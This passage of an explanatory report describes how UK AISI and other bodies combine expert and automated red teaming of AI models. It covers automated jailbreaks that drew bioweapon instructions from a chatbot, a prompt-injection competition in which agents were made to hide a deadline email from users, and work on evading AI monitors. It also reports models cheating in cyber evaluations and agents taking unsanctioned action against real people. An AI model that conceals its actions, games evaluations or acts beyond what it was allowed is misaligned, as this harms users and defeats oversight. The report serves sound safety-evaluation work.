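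The case for experts is stronger when an attack depends on specialist knowledge. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a tester may need to know alternative notations for a chemical compound to get a request past a safeguard. In the same report, the Forum acknowledges that manual testing takes a lot of time and that even expert teams can miss new attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum calls for human attackers most explicitly in its brief on languages other than English, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief recommends that native speakers carry out the attempts to draw harmful answers from a model. It also advises developers against relying solely on machine-translated English benchmarks or on unvalidated AI judges.

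Some evidence supports the warning about judges. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partners from several other governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards. In several of the languages, AI judges' ratings differed materially from those of human experts, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. An automated red team that used the same judges in those languages would probably report the wrong success rate, however good its attacks were. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to validate AI judges separately for each language and cultural context, but does not reject them altogether.

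This advice may be hard to follow, because testing whether a model would help a Telugu speaker make a virus would require people who know both Telugu and virology, and the Forum lists the scarcity of such experts as a problem. The Forum also advises testers to try combinations, since attackers can mix languages, scripts and dialects in a single prompt. Ten languages make 45 pairs, before counting different scripts and dialects. A few native speakers could hardly test them all by hand, so they would probably need software to generate variations of their attacks.

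## How does the UK AI Security Institute combine experts and automated attacks?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI models itself, so we can compare what it writes about red teaming with what its own red team does. The UK government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI isn't a regulator, and companies decide for themselves whether to release the models it tests. Its statements about method describe its own work and don't bind anyone else.

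### Automated tests first, then experts

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) lists automated capability assessments and red teaming as separate methods, alongside uplift studies and tests of AI agents. The automated assessments are sets of questions, which AISI calls "broad but shallow." In red teaming, experts in a field spend time with a model, testing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards. The automated assessments come first, and their results help the experts decide where to focus.

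AISI's definition is narrower than the one in Executive Order 14110, which doesn't specify who does the testing. An attack run entirely by a program would not count as red teaming under AISI's definition. But AISI wrote that its methods could go beyond the ones it listed, so it didn't rule out automated attacks.

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out the sequence in three tiers.

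| Tier | Who does the work | When AISI uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | For a quick look at many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Software and people, with some expert red teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
| 3 | Mostly people, with full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study | After a big jump in capability or worrying results in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

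Suppose a company gives AISI a new model six weeks before release. In Tier 1, AISI uses software to test it on hundreds of chemistry and biology questions, and a language model grades the answers using rubrics that experts wrote. The new model also searches for hidden flags in simulated computer systems. It scores about the same as earlier models on the cyber tests, but it is much better at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

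The biology result triggers Tier 2, in which staff adjust the prompts by hand to get the model's best performance, develop new attacks on its safeguards, and read individual successes and failures. If the laboratory advice still looks good, AISI moves to Tier 3, in which biologists work with the model at length. They might take it through the defined steps of one scenario, or start from a broad goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and explore how far the model can get. The six weeks may well be over by this stage. AISI described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal it had not yet reached.

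If the Tier 1 tests miss a dangerous capability, the biologists may never see the model. AISI recognized this problem and said it was an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from a higher one. It also warned against making strong claims based on automated capability tests alone, because they don't mirror real use, may not bring out a model's full abilities and can contain grading errors. This warning did not cover automated attackers.

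Expert red teaming costs more than automated testing and covers fewer areas, and AISI usually tested each scenario only once. A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so a single refusal is weak evidence. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, gave a similar reason for combining methods. They wrote that "there is no one test which is the test," and that AISI needed automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies to get a full view of a model's risks. AISI had evaluated 16 models by then.

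### How good was the automated grader?

AISI had already checked one of its automated graders against people. In May 2024, it published results for five language models that had answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology (AISI, 2024). Another language model graded the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and AISI compared a sample of these grades with those of human graders.

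The automated grader marked as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that people had judged incorrect, but it often disagreed with people about what counted as partly correct. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the grader and the humans and 0.8 among the humans. AISI said it had since improved the grader.

Partial answers matter in red teaming because a reply that gets four of five steps right may give an attacker most of what they need.

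In the same exercise, AISI tested the safeguards of four of the models. It used one fairly basic attack per model, refining it on a small set of questions before trying it on others. Every model complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. People had designed the attacks, but software could carry them out with a few calls to another model. So within three months of defining red teaming as work for experts, AISI was using attacks that could be automated.

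A language model and, in some cases, human experts graded whether the models complied. AISI also asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects before and after the attack, and found no substantial drop in the quality of their answers. This is a reasonable substitute for directly measuring whether the harmful answers were correct, which AISI did not do, but a model that answers ordinary virology questions correctly could still get dangerous ones wrong.

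### Experts who build attackers

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, still describes expert red teaming as the work of human subject-matter experts. AISI measured the strength of safeguards by how long its experts needed to break them, and compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a range of malicious requests) in every system it had tested.

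Expert time is a sensible measure when experts do the attacking, but it is harder to interpret when software does more of the work. A tool that took three weeks to build might break the next model overnight with only ten minutes of human attention, and the expert time could then be counted as either ten minutes or three weeks.

On February 17, 2026, AISI's red team announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

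The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team used another automated tool that May. Four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. They first asked it themselves in various ways. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave detailed instructions. The red team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

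In NIST's terms, this is human/AI red teaming. People chose the target and the forbidden request, and the tool generated many attack attempts. The article doesn't say who judged whether the instructions would have worked. That needs a separate check because a model can comply with a request but give inaccurate information, as AISI notes in its trends report.

The experts in such an exercise may also differ from those AISI had in mind in 2024, who knew subjects such as biology. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, an AISI post from September 2025, says AISI's safeguards work with companies involves experts in adversarial machine learning, who know how to break models. Their work is probably easier to automate than a virologist's.

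Testers still need to choose attacks carefully when they automate them. In November 2026, AISI's red team published a case study of how the choice of attacks can produce misleading tests of AI monitors, which are systems that watch an AI for misbehavior. A monitor that catches 99% of badly chosen attacks may still be easy to evade.

Automated scoring also needs checking, even when the result seems as clear as whether a model found a hidden flag. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A person or another program has to check how the model got the flag.

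People also have to keep the test contained. Later in 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations. These agents were the systems being tested, not AISI's attackers, but an automated attacker that is a capable agent would presumably need similar supervision.

Companies can make AISI's work easier by giving it access that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI said that in May 2025 AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance.

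AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Its expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that the attack took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. "Expert red-teamers" could describe people typing prompts or people running an automated tool, so readers can no longer infer much from the phrase about how a test was done.

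### A competition with 464 participants

AISI also helped sponsor a public red-teaming competition that drew on far more people than AISI's staff. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results. The AI company Gray Swan hosted the competition and wrote the paper with contributors from AISI, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

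The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would process, such as emails, web pages or code. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user.

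After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about one success in 31 attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure how often such attacks succeed in real life, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, and the organizers had asked companies to switch off extra filters. Participants could also choose which models and scenarios to attack.

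People supplied the attacks but software judged them, so this was not purely human red teaming. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The researchers based the language model's pass mark on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

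CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains why the agency values human red-teamers. Real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular targets and defenses, so security tests have to adapt too. CAISI says competitions offer a better opportunity to measure how defenses will hold up against these attackers, especially when models already resist known, static attacks.

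This favors people over a fixed list of old attacks, but not necessarily over an automated attacker that adapts. Dziemian and colleagues mention several automated methods, including Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, but the main text of their paper doesn't compare any with the participants. The competition therefore shows that people found flaws in all 13 models, but it doesn't show that automated attacks would have missed those flaws.

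Some of the results suggest how experts and automated attacks might work together. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Software could probably produce such variations once a person has come up with the idea. The number of successes also grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no clear sign that participants were running out of successful attacks. They needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, and a program could easily take over that tedious work.

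None of this shows that a program would have produced the original idea. A fair comparison would give people and automated attackers the same scenarios, judges and number of attempts, then check whether they found the same flaws. AISI and CAISI receive the full data from the competition, so they could at least supply the human results.

### International guidance that leaves out red teaming

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance on automated testing for third-party evaluators. The guidance builds on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

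The document is the Network's, not AISI's alone. The UK is a member, and AISI said in February that the UK was the Network's coordinator for 2026 and would lead work on more detailed practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document on July 23 as the Network's first best-practice guidance. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also attributes it to the Network in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

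The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers existing tests that software scores, mainly tests of what models can do. The Network acknowledges that some red teaming can be automated, but the guidance excludes all red teaming. Its only example of automation is refusal testing, which checks whether a model declines harmful requests. This example gives little guidance on automated attackers that adapt.

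The advice on scoring is still useful for red teams. The Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, as AISI did in 2024. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

The Network says automated evaluations are often best used to complement manual methods, for example as a screening tool alongside periodic human review. It left out red teaming and some other areas, which it says it may cover in future publications. AISI expects the next round of work to pay particular attention to AI agents.
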